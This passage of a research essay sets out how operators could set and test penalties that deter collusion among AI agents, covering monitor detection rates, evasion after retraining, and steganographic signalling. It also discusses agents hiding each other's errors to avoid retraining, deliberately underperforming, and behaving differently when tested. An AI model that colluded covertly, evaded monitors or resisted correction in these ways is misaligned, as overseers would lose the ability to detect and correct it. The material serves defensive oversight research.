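The net gain from colluding also rises when the cost of colluding falls. In the peer-review model, writing a convincing inflated review by hand costs 40% of what it is worth to its beneficiary, and 68.2% of reviewers can sustain collusion. With a language model's help, the cost falls to 8% and the share rises to 91.9%, although detection and sanctions stay the same. An operator should therefore specify which changes would require a new measurement.

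The probability of detection depends on the monitor. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that only read messages from those that also inspect the agents' internal states, and passive monitors from active ones that can insert messages or alter the agents. An operator who measures detection with access to internal states cannot assume the same rate for a monitor that only reads messages.

The penalty, F, has to be in the same units as the gain. One sanction that Idowu and colleagues describe makes agents with low scores less likely to win valuable transactions. If this costs an agent 2 per round for 30 rounds, starting immediately, F is about 31 at a discount factor of 0.95. Another sanction penalises an agent for the rounds that led up to a collusive outcome as well as the latest one, so F is the sum of those deductions.

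### From a detection rate to a penalty

Garra specified enforcement completely. From round 25 onwards, the chance of detection in that experiment is

φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average index − 0.2) + 0.5 × latest increase in the index

with a maximum of 1. At a steady monopoly price this gives 0.66. But Garra chose the constants to make enforcement reasonable and does not claim that they are optimal. The formula also sets φ by decree. An operator with a real monitor has to measure how often it catches collusion.

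Suppose the collusive gain g is 3 per round and false alarms can be ignored for now. The operator stages 100 collusive rounds, and the monitor catches 12. If we take 12% as the detection probability p, the break-even penalty g/p is 25.

With a sample of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 6.4% to 20%. If the true rate were 6.4%, the monitor would still catch 12 or more in about one test in forty. At a 6.4% detection rate, a penalty of 25 reduces colluders' gain by only 1.6 per round on average, leaving them almost half of it. Using the lower bound raises the required penalty to 47.

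More staged rounds narrow the gap. If the monitor catches 120 of 1,000, the lower bound is about 10% and the required penalty is 30. If it catches none of 100, the lower bound is zero, so the test can't show that any finite penalty is enough.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that staged collusion is easier to catch than real collusion. Schroeder de Witt points out that once agents can authenticate their messages, an overseer can no longer pose as a partner to find out whether a hidden channel exists. The staged rounds might then exclude the channel that the agents use.

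### Detection after the agents adapt

Now suppose the operator trains the agents against the monitor and repeats the test. This time the monitor catches 4 rounds in 100. Deterrence requires a penalty of 75 at the point estimate, and about 270 at the lower bound on detection of about 1.1%.

| Test | Caught | Penalty from point estimate | Penalty from lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 12 of 100 | 25 | 47 |
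| After retraining | 4 of 100 | 75 | About 270 |

Even 47, the cautious penalty figure from before retraining, is now too low. At 4% detection, it reduces colluders' payoff by an average of 1.9 per round, less than the 3 they gain by colluding. The operator must therefore calculate the threshold from the detection rate after adaptation, and state how much adaptation the claim allows, for example 50,000 training rounds in which every penalty reaches the agents. Without such a limit, anyone could dismiss a successful test by saying that the agents needed more time.

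A larger penalty may also make agents better at evasion, since it gives training more reason to favour behaviour that the monitor misses. The detection probability then depends on the penalty, and the condition becomes

F × p(F) > g

If detection falls to 1% when the operator raises the penalty to 270, colluders face an expected penalty of 2.7 per round, which is still less than they gain by colluding. The operator therefore has to measure detection at the penalty it intends to use.

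The safety margin covers errors in the model, and past errors give some idea of how large it should be. In the peer-review simulation, the formula predicted that collusion would become unsustainable at a detection rate of 11.3% per review. The measured transition came at 7.9%, because colluders competed for the same assignments and a larger group was easier to detect. That error favoured the defender. The outdated price estimate in the earlier pricing example worked against the defender, raising the required penalty from 60 to 100. Allowing for a proportionally equal error would raise 270 to about 450.

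A complete claim could then take this form:

*In this market, after these two models have trained for 50,000 rounds with a penalty of 450 in force, a monitor that reads all messages and prices catches at least 1.1% of collusive rounds. Colluding earns an agent at most 3 per round more than any permitted behaviour. The agents earn less by colluding than by complying, and they collude in fewer than 1% of rounds.*

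Each sentence contains a number that a measurement could contradict. The claim still ignores false alarms, which limit how high the penalty can go.

### How harsh a penalty can be

Let B be what an honest agent gains per round from taking part instead of staying out. Once the agent's average loss from false alarms (aF, where a is the false-alarm rate) exceeds B, its owner would do better to withdraw it, and an agent trained on its own rewards would learn to avoid the task. An acceptable penalty therefore has to satisfy

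g/(p − a) < F < B/a

Some penalty meets both conditions only if

p/a > 1 + g/B

In the standard pricing market, a seller earns 0.22 per round from competing and a further 0.115 from full collusion, so the monitor has to flag collusion about 1.5 times as often as honest pricing. The requirement is stricter where honest work earns little compared with collusion. If the honest payoff (B) is 1 and the extra gain from collusion (g) is 3, collusion has to trigger penalties more than four times as often as honest work does.

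The table applies these limits to the two tests. It assumes the operator has watched enough honest rounds to know that the false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Detection rate used | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest that honest agents accept |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, before retraining | 27 | 100 |
| 6.4%, its lower bound | 56 | 100 |
| 4%, after retraining | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1%, its lower bound | About 3,000 | 100 |

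After retraining, no penalty is both large enough and acceptable. Uncertainty about false alarms can also rule out every penalty before retraining. If the monitor flags 10 of 1,000 honest rounds, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, and with the lower bound on detection, the smallest effective penalty rises to 66 and the largest acceptable one falls to 55. Testing more honest rounds could show that some penalties meet both conditions.

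A flat payment that refunds the average false penalty would lift the upper limit, though it would not protect an honest agent from a single large penalty.

Penalties can end useful cooperation well before they make honest agents withdraw. Suppose that the monitor flags 1% of rounds in which honest agents work alone and 3% of those in which they openly cooperate. With a penalty of 50, cooperating adds 1 per round to each agent's expected penalty, so agents will give up any cooperation that gains them less than that. Reward collapsed under Liu's strictest setting, which illustrates the risk of penalties that ordinary success can trigger.

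A narrower definition of the forbidden behaviour reduces this cost. Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer of CURB, their deduction for retaliation, choose which actions count as defection, and suggest targeting only coordination that harms third parties. This requires knowing beforehand which patterns are harmful and classifying them accurately. In their formula for the standard market, an error rate of 10% raises the sufficient deduction from about 2.9 to 7 times the monopoly profit, and at about 17% no finite deduction is enough.

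### When no penalty is acceptable

If no penalty falls within the range, the operator can try to improve the monitor. In the example, raising the detection rate after retraining from 4% to 8% lowers the smallest effective penalty from 100 to 43, if the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Basing penalties on prices or other outcomes may improve detection where messages reveal too little.

Lowering the gain also helps. If g falls from 3 to 1.5, a penalty between 50 and 100 works even at 4% detection. Conferences can lower g by assigning some reviewers at random, so that collusive bids succeed less often. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* points out that colluders then also can't tell a partner who broke the deal from one who was unlucky. If a bid succeeds one time in three, even a loyal partner has about a 4% chance of missing eight assignments in a row. Colluders who wait that long before ending the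 deal let a cheat benefit for eight rounds, and those who act sooner often punish loyal partners. When bids rarely succeed, no waiting time both limits cheating and spares loyal partners.

Restricting communication makes covert coordination harder, but reducing the number of hidden bits does not always reduce harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on capacity also limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the agents have no shared sense of which fact matters most, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact. That fact may contain very little information. For example, whether a patient has a condition that affects 1% of people carries about 0.08 bits on average.

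If the range is still empty after all of these measures, the operator should not deploy the agents together on that task. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying agents before they enter a market. A threshold could be one of the certification tests, with an empty range as grounds for refusing certification.

### What a hidden signal is worth

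The gain from collusion is easy to measure when agents fix prices, but harder when they exchange secrets. One approach is to measure how much a hidden message improves the receiver's decisions. Suppose a takeover bid is equally likely to go ahead or fail, and buying the company's shares earns 10 if it goes ahead and loses 10 if it fails. Without further information, buying is worth nothing on average. An agent that receives one hidden bit that reveals the outcome buys only when the bid will go ahead, and gains 5 on average. If the message has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty must be above 100 to deter the receiver. In this example, a much longer hidden message that didn't help the agent decide whether to buy would be worth nothing.

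Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this idea into a measure called the steganographic gap. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both perform the same task with and without the message:

gap = (receiver's score with message − without) − (sentinel's score with message − without)

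If the score is the agents' reward, the gap estimates what the hidden part of the message is worth to the receiver. In the takeover example, the sentinel learns nothing and the gap is 5. The method needs no sample of innocent messages for comparison, and in principle it works even if the message is statistically identical to an innocent one.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on artificial codes. They trained a language model to track a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's own notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model trained without code words missed 92% of the notes' value, while a sentinel that could decode one word for each side of the coin missed 29%. The model was sending messages to itself, so these tests do not show how large the gap would be when agents collude.

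The estimate depends on the choice of sentinel and task. The measured gap will be too large if the sentinel is merely less capable, and too small if the receiver deliberately performs badly during the test. An operator who relied on an estimate that was too small would set the penalty too low. In another experiment, the researchers encoded the words in a model's reasoning but left the numerals readable. The gap was near zero for solving mathematics problems, but much larger for finding remarks that showed the model knew it was being evaluated.

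The operator must also be able to replay the message safely and observe its effect within the test, so information that an agent would use only months later appears worthless. A gap of zero does not rule out collusion, since two sellers can coordinate through public prices that everybody understands. The gap also leaves out the sender's gain, which the operator needs to know because the sender decides whether to signal.

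### Gains with no price

Some gains from collusion may not appear in any reward. Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a main goal and conditions on how to pursue it, but note that the two may be inseparable when training with human feedback defines them only implicitly. An operator then cannot work out the value of colluding from the objective. For example, two agents might hide each other's errors because the operator would otherwise retrain them. If they do this to preserve their current behaviour, avoiding retraining is part of their gain, even if hiding the errors earns no extra reward.

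An operator could try to estimate how much an agent values avoiding a penalty from the choices it makes. If the agent gives up a reward of 10 to avoid retraining but not a reward of 11, the operator can treat avoiding retraining as worth about 10 to the agent. This works only if the agent's choices are consistent. If they change with the wording of the question, the operator has no stable figure to put into the formula. An agent that recognises the test may also misstate its preferences.

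Without a price, the operator can still state the largest gain that the penalty outweighs. Leaving false alarms aside, a penalty of 450 with a detection rate of at least 1.1% outweighs any gain up to about 5 per round, so the claim holds only for gains below that amount. No fine can deter an agent that values avoiding modification more than anything the operator could take away. Using retraining as the penalty would give such an agent more to lose if caught, but also a stronger reason to evade the monitor.

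### Harms too large to leave to deterrence

The break-even penalty depends on what agents gain, not on the harm they cause, so the same threshold can apply to a small overcharge and to a disaster. But deterrence usually leaves some collusion. If agents still collude in one round out of 10,000, the average loss per round is 0.0005 when each case does harm worth 5, and 1,000 when each case does harm worth 10 million. At the higher level of harm, even one case may be unacceptable, whatever the average.

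A penalty also comes after the act. Measuring the effect of hidden signals has the same weakness. As Schroeder de Witt observes, it helps only if the effect becomes visible in time to prevent the harm. Schroeder de Witt instead proposes designing systems that limit the worst outcome even if agents communicate secretly. For agents that make payments, this could mean a low cap on their combined transfers and human approval for anything above it. The threshold then only has to cover collusion that is still possible within those limits.

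## How could such a threshold be tested?

Once an operator has stated a detection rate, a penalty and an upper limit on collusion, experiments can check each figure. But collusion can fall for reasons unrelated to the size of the penalty. The agents may have obeyed a notice, moved to signals that the monitor misses, or never learned to collude. A test programme has to rule out these explanations, and the six steps below are one way to do so.

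### Step 1: a task in which collusion pays

Liu's agents gained nothing from secrecy, so the experiment could not show whether a penalty outweighed a gain. A test needs a task in which colluders gain a known amount over the best permitted behaviour and someone else suffers a measurable loss. The standard pricing market meets both conditions for tacit collusion.

Researchers could test for covert collusion by adapting the takeover example. One agent knows whether the bid will go ahead and exchanges routine messages with a second agent that trades the shares. If the two agents split the trading profit and pass one hidden bit per round, each earns an average of 2.5 per round, and the people they trade with lose 5. Without that bit, the trader earns nothing on average, so a steady profit is evidence that the first agent passed on the secret.

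The researchers first run the task without a defence. If the agents rarely collude, there is nothing to deter and the test should stop. New agents also need to behave acceptably before they learn to collude. Before choosing the code-review game, Cahyono tried a pricing duopoly and an auction with several buyers and sellers, but abandoned both because new agents did not compete in them. Nobody could have told whether later high prices were lasting collusion or the model's usual way of playing.

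Douglas and colleagues found that the way agents explore can decide whether prices end up high, so the defended and undefended groups should explore equally. Liu's circuit breaker makes agents choose more randomly after each reset, which could reduce collusion without any deterrence.

### Step 2: different penalties with the same expected cost

Next, the researchers vary the detection probability p and the penalty F independently. Suppose again that colluding earns an agent 3 per round, betraying a partner earns 5 once, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the agents can resume colluding after each penalty, only the product pF matters to a calculating agent. Collusion becomes unstable when pF exceeds 2.75 and unprofitable when it exceeds 3. (If detection ended collusion for good, frequent detection would deter more than rare detection at the same pF, which would spoil the comparison.)

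| Expected penalty per round (pF) | F at 5% detection | F at 20% detection | F at 50% detection | A calculating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 3 | Colludes |
| 2.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 5 | Colludes |
| 3.5 | 70 | 17.5 | 7 | Stops |
| 6 | 120 | 30 | 12 | Stops |

An agent that weighs expected penalties against gains should behave the same way across a row and change its behaviour between the second and third rows. If collusion falls from left to right within a row, the agent responds more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity. Learning agents could also show this pattern because they have rarely experienced a penalty that is applied only 5% of the time, so researchers should record how many penalties each agent received.

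Tests on language-model agents should also vary the wording of the notice while keeping the penalty the same. One group could get no notice, a second could read the odds and size of the deduction, and a third could also read that collusion is forbidden. If collusion changes with the notice but barely changes when the penalty doubles, the break-even calculation does not describe these agents.

The choice of currency should make no difference either, because multiplying every gain and penalty by ten leaves the break-even detection rate unchanged. But when Tran and Yu multiplied the prices and costs in their pricing game by ten, the average price charged by Qwen3-8B, prompted but not trained for the game, fell from 1.86 to 0.98 on an index where 1 is the monopoly price. The model was reacting to the numerals as well as to the incentives, so a penalty threshold measured on such an agent in one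 currency might not hold in another.

### Controls for other explanations

A penalty interrupts the agents and may make them more cautious in general. To control for these effects, a test can use a sham penalty that produces the same notices and interruptions but deducts nothing. In a stricter version, each agent receives the deductions that an agent in a separate run incurred, so it loses just as much reward, but the losses don't depend on its own conduct. If collusion falls as far under the sham penalty as under the real one, the incentive did not cause the fall.

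Another group of agents reads a prohibition that nobody enforces. Comparing it with a group that faces both the prohibition and the penalty shows what enforcement adds. The comparison is needed because language-model agents can respond to a warning alone, as Garra's did.

A test must measure harm independently of the monitor's score, since agents can learn to lower the score without helping the victim. They can do this when the score is based on market division, as in the Cournot experiment. In the pricing market, the overcharge measures the harm directly.

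*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, scores collusion by the true outcome of the task. One of its measures is the average reward of the colluding coalition minus that of the honest agents. In a ticket-handling task, a language-model monitor cut the success rate of compromised agents by 60 percentage points but did not measurably reduce collusion. A monitor that reduces one kind of misbehaviour may therefore not reduce another.

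Researchers also need to check that their test can detect a threshold when one exists. Tran and Yu included agents instructed to punish price cuts, and checked that their test identified them. The equivalent here is a scripted agent that calculates its expected payoff and stops colluding at the break-even point. If the experiment does not recover that point, the set-up is faulty.

Agents that have learned nothing are the other extreme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that pairs with random pricing tables returned to their old price after a disturbance in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. Much of the behaviour that looked strategic therefore did not require training.

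### Step 3: monitors that the agents have not trained against

The agents continue training with the penalty in force. Afterwards, the researchers measure detection with the monitor that set the penalties and with other monitors whose verdicts the agents never received.

Suppose the original and withheld monitors both catch 12% of collusive rounds at first. If the original monitor catches 4% after training, the withheld monitor still catches 12%, and the victims lose as much as before, the agents have learned to evade one particular monitor. If both rates fall and the losses continue, the evasion is more general. Only a fall in the victims' losses is evidence that the agents collude less. In the takeover task, the trader's profit provides this check even if every monitor fails.

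A withheld monitor is of little use if it misses the same kinds of collusion as the original monitor. At least one withheld monitor should use different evidence, such as prices or the models' internal activations instead of messages. Once the operator adjusts the defence in response to a withheld monitor's results, the next test needs a new withheld monitor.

### Step 4: the best way to collude

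Showing that the defence makes collusion unprofitable requires searching for the most profitable way to collude under it, while keeping the monitor and penalty rule fixed. Observing that agents did not collude is not enough, because they may have missed a profitable way to do so.

For agents with small tables, dynamic programming can find the exact best response to a fixed partner, as in the audit of Q-learning agents. For larger agents, researchers have to train pairs specifically to maximise their joint reward after penalties. They should start some pairs already colluding, give others a ready-made code, and vary the training method. A search that begins only with honest agents might never find a scheme that requires both agents to change at once.

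If a pair earns more after penalties than honest agents do, the incentive claim is false, even if ordinary training never produced such a pair. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since a better method might still succeed. The researchers should therefore also build a colluding pair by hand. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly wrote two punishment strategies into the same 225-row table their agents used. Both worked, so the table's size did not cause the agents' failure to punish.

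### Step 5: removing the penalty

If collusion stops, the agents may still be ready to collude but deterred by the penalty, or they may have lost the ability to coordinate. To find out, researchers can save the agents' state and continue from several copies. One copy keeps the penalty, another loses it, and others also get new partners.

If collusion returns soon after the penalty ends, and faster than new agents learn it, the penalty was probably suppressing it. If it returns only as fast as new agents learn it, the agents have lost their earlier coordination. Collusion that never returns is harder to interpret, because agents that have stopped trying it cannot discover that it is no longer penalised. Pairing agents with new partners helps to separate these cases. An agent that complies with its old partner but colludes with an experienced colluder still knows how to collude.

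Copies can also diverge by chance. Tran and Yu gave their copies the same random seeds, and first compared copies in which nothing had changed. Copies of models they ran themselves gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. Copies of models reached through OpenAI's interface, which does not guarantee repeatable answers, did so in only 23% to 45%. Tests on such models need many more repetitions before a difference between copies can be distinguished from chance.

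Agents might also repeat what they did earlier out of habit. Cahyono tested this by taking histories from before collusion had formed, which were mostly rejections, and changing the rule to allow agents to accept a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agent's first verdict was to accept. Habit alone therefore did not explain why agents with a history of colluding continued after their reward had stopped.

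### Step 6: what honest agents lose

The researchers should also apply the same penalty to a control group of agents that cannot collude, such as sellers that each face a scripted competitive rival, so that any penalty in this group is a false alarm. They should vary costs and demand, because honest sellers then change prices together and may look like colluders. The Cournot experiment had no such control group.

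The test also has to compare honest agents' performance with and without the defence, including on work that requires legitimate cooperation. A defence can lower performance without issuing a penalty, for instance if agents stop sending useful messages that might look suspicious.

### How many runs are enough

The unit of analysis should be the training run, started from its own random seed. The 10,000 rounds within a run are not independent observations, because an agent that has learned to collude will do so in most of them. In one of Tran and Yu's experiments, four of nine seeds produced agents that punished price cuts effectively. The exact 95% confidence interval is 14% to 79%, and more rounds with the same nine agents would not narrow it. Similarly, Cahyono made 1,325 runs but calculated the intervals from the 15 saved histories for each model, because runs that continue the same history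 are related.

If 5% of runs produced collusion, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046), so finding none does not show that the rate is zero. After n runs without collusion, the rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. To support a limit of 1%, the operator needs 299 runs without collusion.

To show that a defence does not change something, such as the performance of honest agents, researchers can use an equivalence test. A statistically non-significant result is not enough, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. In an equivalence test, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 2% of honest profit. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually the 90% interval) lies within that margin.

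*ORBIT* estimated the monitor's effect on collusion at zero, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 14 percentage points to an increase of 14. The monitor might therefore have had a moderate effect in either direction. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about eight times as many runs.

### Auditing prices for regret

Outside the laboratory, a regulator can rarely retrain a company's agents or remove their penalties. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only records from one seller's algorithm. The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others.

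The measure is calibrated regret, another name for the internal regret that Nisan and Zerah use. The auditor finds the best replacement for each price the seller charged and adds up the gains. In the standard market, a seller that always charges the monopoly price against a rival doing the same has a regret of about 0.07 per round, the amount it would gain by undercutting. If every seller's regret approaches zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, in which no seller gains by departing from its prices. In the standard market this means competitive prices.

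The seller records three things in each round: the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew, and its sales. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. To estimate what other prices would have sold, the auditor divides the sales at each posted price by the probability of posting it. A price that the seller tries in 1% of rounds counts a hundredfold when it appears, which makes the estimate right on average.
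2. The auditor calculates the regret for every production cost within a plausible range and keeps the lowest result.
3. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level, r.

The margin shrinks slowly. The number of rounds sufficient for a reliable verdict is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, m the lowest probability with which the seller posts any price, and α the accepted chance of error. In the standard market, take 15 prices up to 1.97, a target of 0.03, a 5% chance of error, and a seller that picks a price at random in 10% of rounds. The formula then gives about 400 billion rounds, or nearly 13,000 years for a seller that changes its price every second. No seller could pass with less than a quarter of that, because the margin alone would exceed the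 limit.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the audit needs a lot of data, and they consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions. Their refined version no longer requires sellers to try every price. If a seller had no chance of posting a given price in a round, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have posted, which is the highest figure compatible with the records. The seller passes only if its regret is low even on this pessimistic assumption, so it still has to experiment. A seller that always charged the equilibrium price of 1.473 would fail, because its records could not rule out that it would have sold just as much at 1.97.

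A colluding seller can pass the test because the auditor does not know its true cost, so it can look like a competitive seller with higher costs. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, this seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the range of plausible costs extends to 0.3. In the standard market, even the full monopoly price would look competitive if the sellers' cost were about 1.53 instead of 1.

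Every seller in the market also has to pass the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and a second then optimises against it, prices can end up near the monopoly level. The second seller can do this with a fixed mix of prices, without reacting to its rival, and both sellers profit. An audit of the first seller alone would find nothing wrong, but Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail.

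Auditing agents one at a time also misses coordination that appears only when the agents are compared. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that bids that look competitive individually can still lower an auctioneer's revenue if they rise and fall together.

A seller can also fail the test without colluding, either because its algorithm is bad at making money or because it keeps prices low now to win customers later. Hartline and colleagues accept the first kind of error, arguing that good algorithms are readily available. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the same argument for requiring low regret by law.

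A regulator that can query the pricing policies directly can examine how they respond to each other. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) represents these responses as a graph in which each pair of prices points to the pair that would follow it. In Q-learning agents, some features of the graph, such as how many price pairs lead directly to the one where the agents settle, correlated strongly with collusive profits. The draft is preliminary, and such correlations do not show that the agents deter each other from undercutting.

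A deterrence test can use a regret audit to measure collusion independently of the monitor. However, the audit covers only the choice of prices, so it cannot detect an agent that passes on a secret.

### What would refute the claim

The operator should write down in advance which results would count against the claim. The example claim in the previous section was that collusion gains at most 3 per round, the penalty is 450 and the detection rate is at least 1.1%. If the search in step 4 finds a way to earn the full 3 while being caught in fewer than one round in 150, the expected penalty is smaller than the gain and the incentive claim is false. About 450 independent rounds of such collusion without a detection would show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is that low. A gain above 3 would also contradict the claim as written, even if the expected penalty were still larger than the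 gain.

The behavioural claim fails if agents collude in clearly more than 1% of rounds after the stated amount of training. The operator cannot defend the claim by arguing that those agents acted against their own interests, because it is about what agents do.

Both claims could be true even if the explanation for them is wrong. If the sham penalty works as well as the real one, or if collusion drops at the same point however much the agents gain from it, something other than the expected penalty is reducing collusion. The defence might still be useful, but the operator couldn't rely on the break-even formula to set the penalty for another task.

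### From small agents to more capable ones

Most of these tests need hundreds of training runs, which is practical only with small agents. These agents may fail to collude because they never find a profitable scheme that a more capable agent might find. Larger models were also better at hiding messages in tests by Motwani and colleagues, so a penalty that deters a small agent could be too low for a larger one that the monitor catches less often.

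Greater capability could also make deterrence easier. A language model that understands a notice can respond to a rare penalty without first incurring it. But it may also detect that it is being tested and comply only then. It is unknown whether greater capability makes deterrence easier or harder overall, and the available evidence does not separate the effects of capability from those of training. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters and tested larger ones only through prompts. Of nine prompted pricing models, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

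The size of the task can change the result even when the learning method stays the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices available to their Q-learning agents from 15 to 200 without giving them more training. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, probably because the agents had too little experience of each situation. A defence tested on the larger task might therefore get credit for preventing collusion that was never likely to develop. Their argument about why prices return after a disturbance relies on a small, finite number of situations, so it does not carry over to neural networks, but tests such as swapping partners and forcing price changes do.

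Researchers can repeat the programme on several sizes of the same model family and look for trends in the expected penalty at which collusion stops, the detection rate after training, and the largest gain from collusion that the search finds. If detection falls steadily with size, the operator has a reason to set a larger safety margin for the next model. A trend in small models may not hold in larger ones, so an operator who replaces the model has to at least search for profitable collusion and measure detection again before relying on the old penalty.
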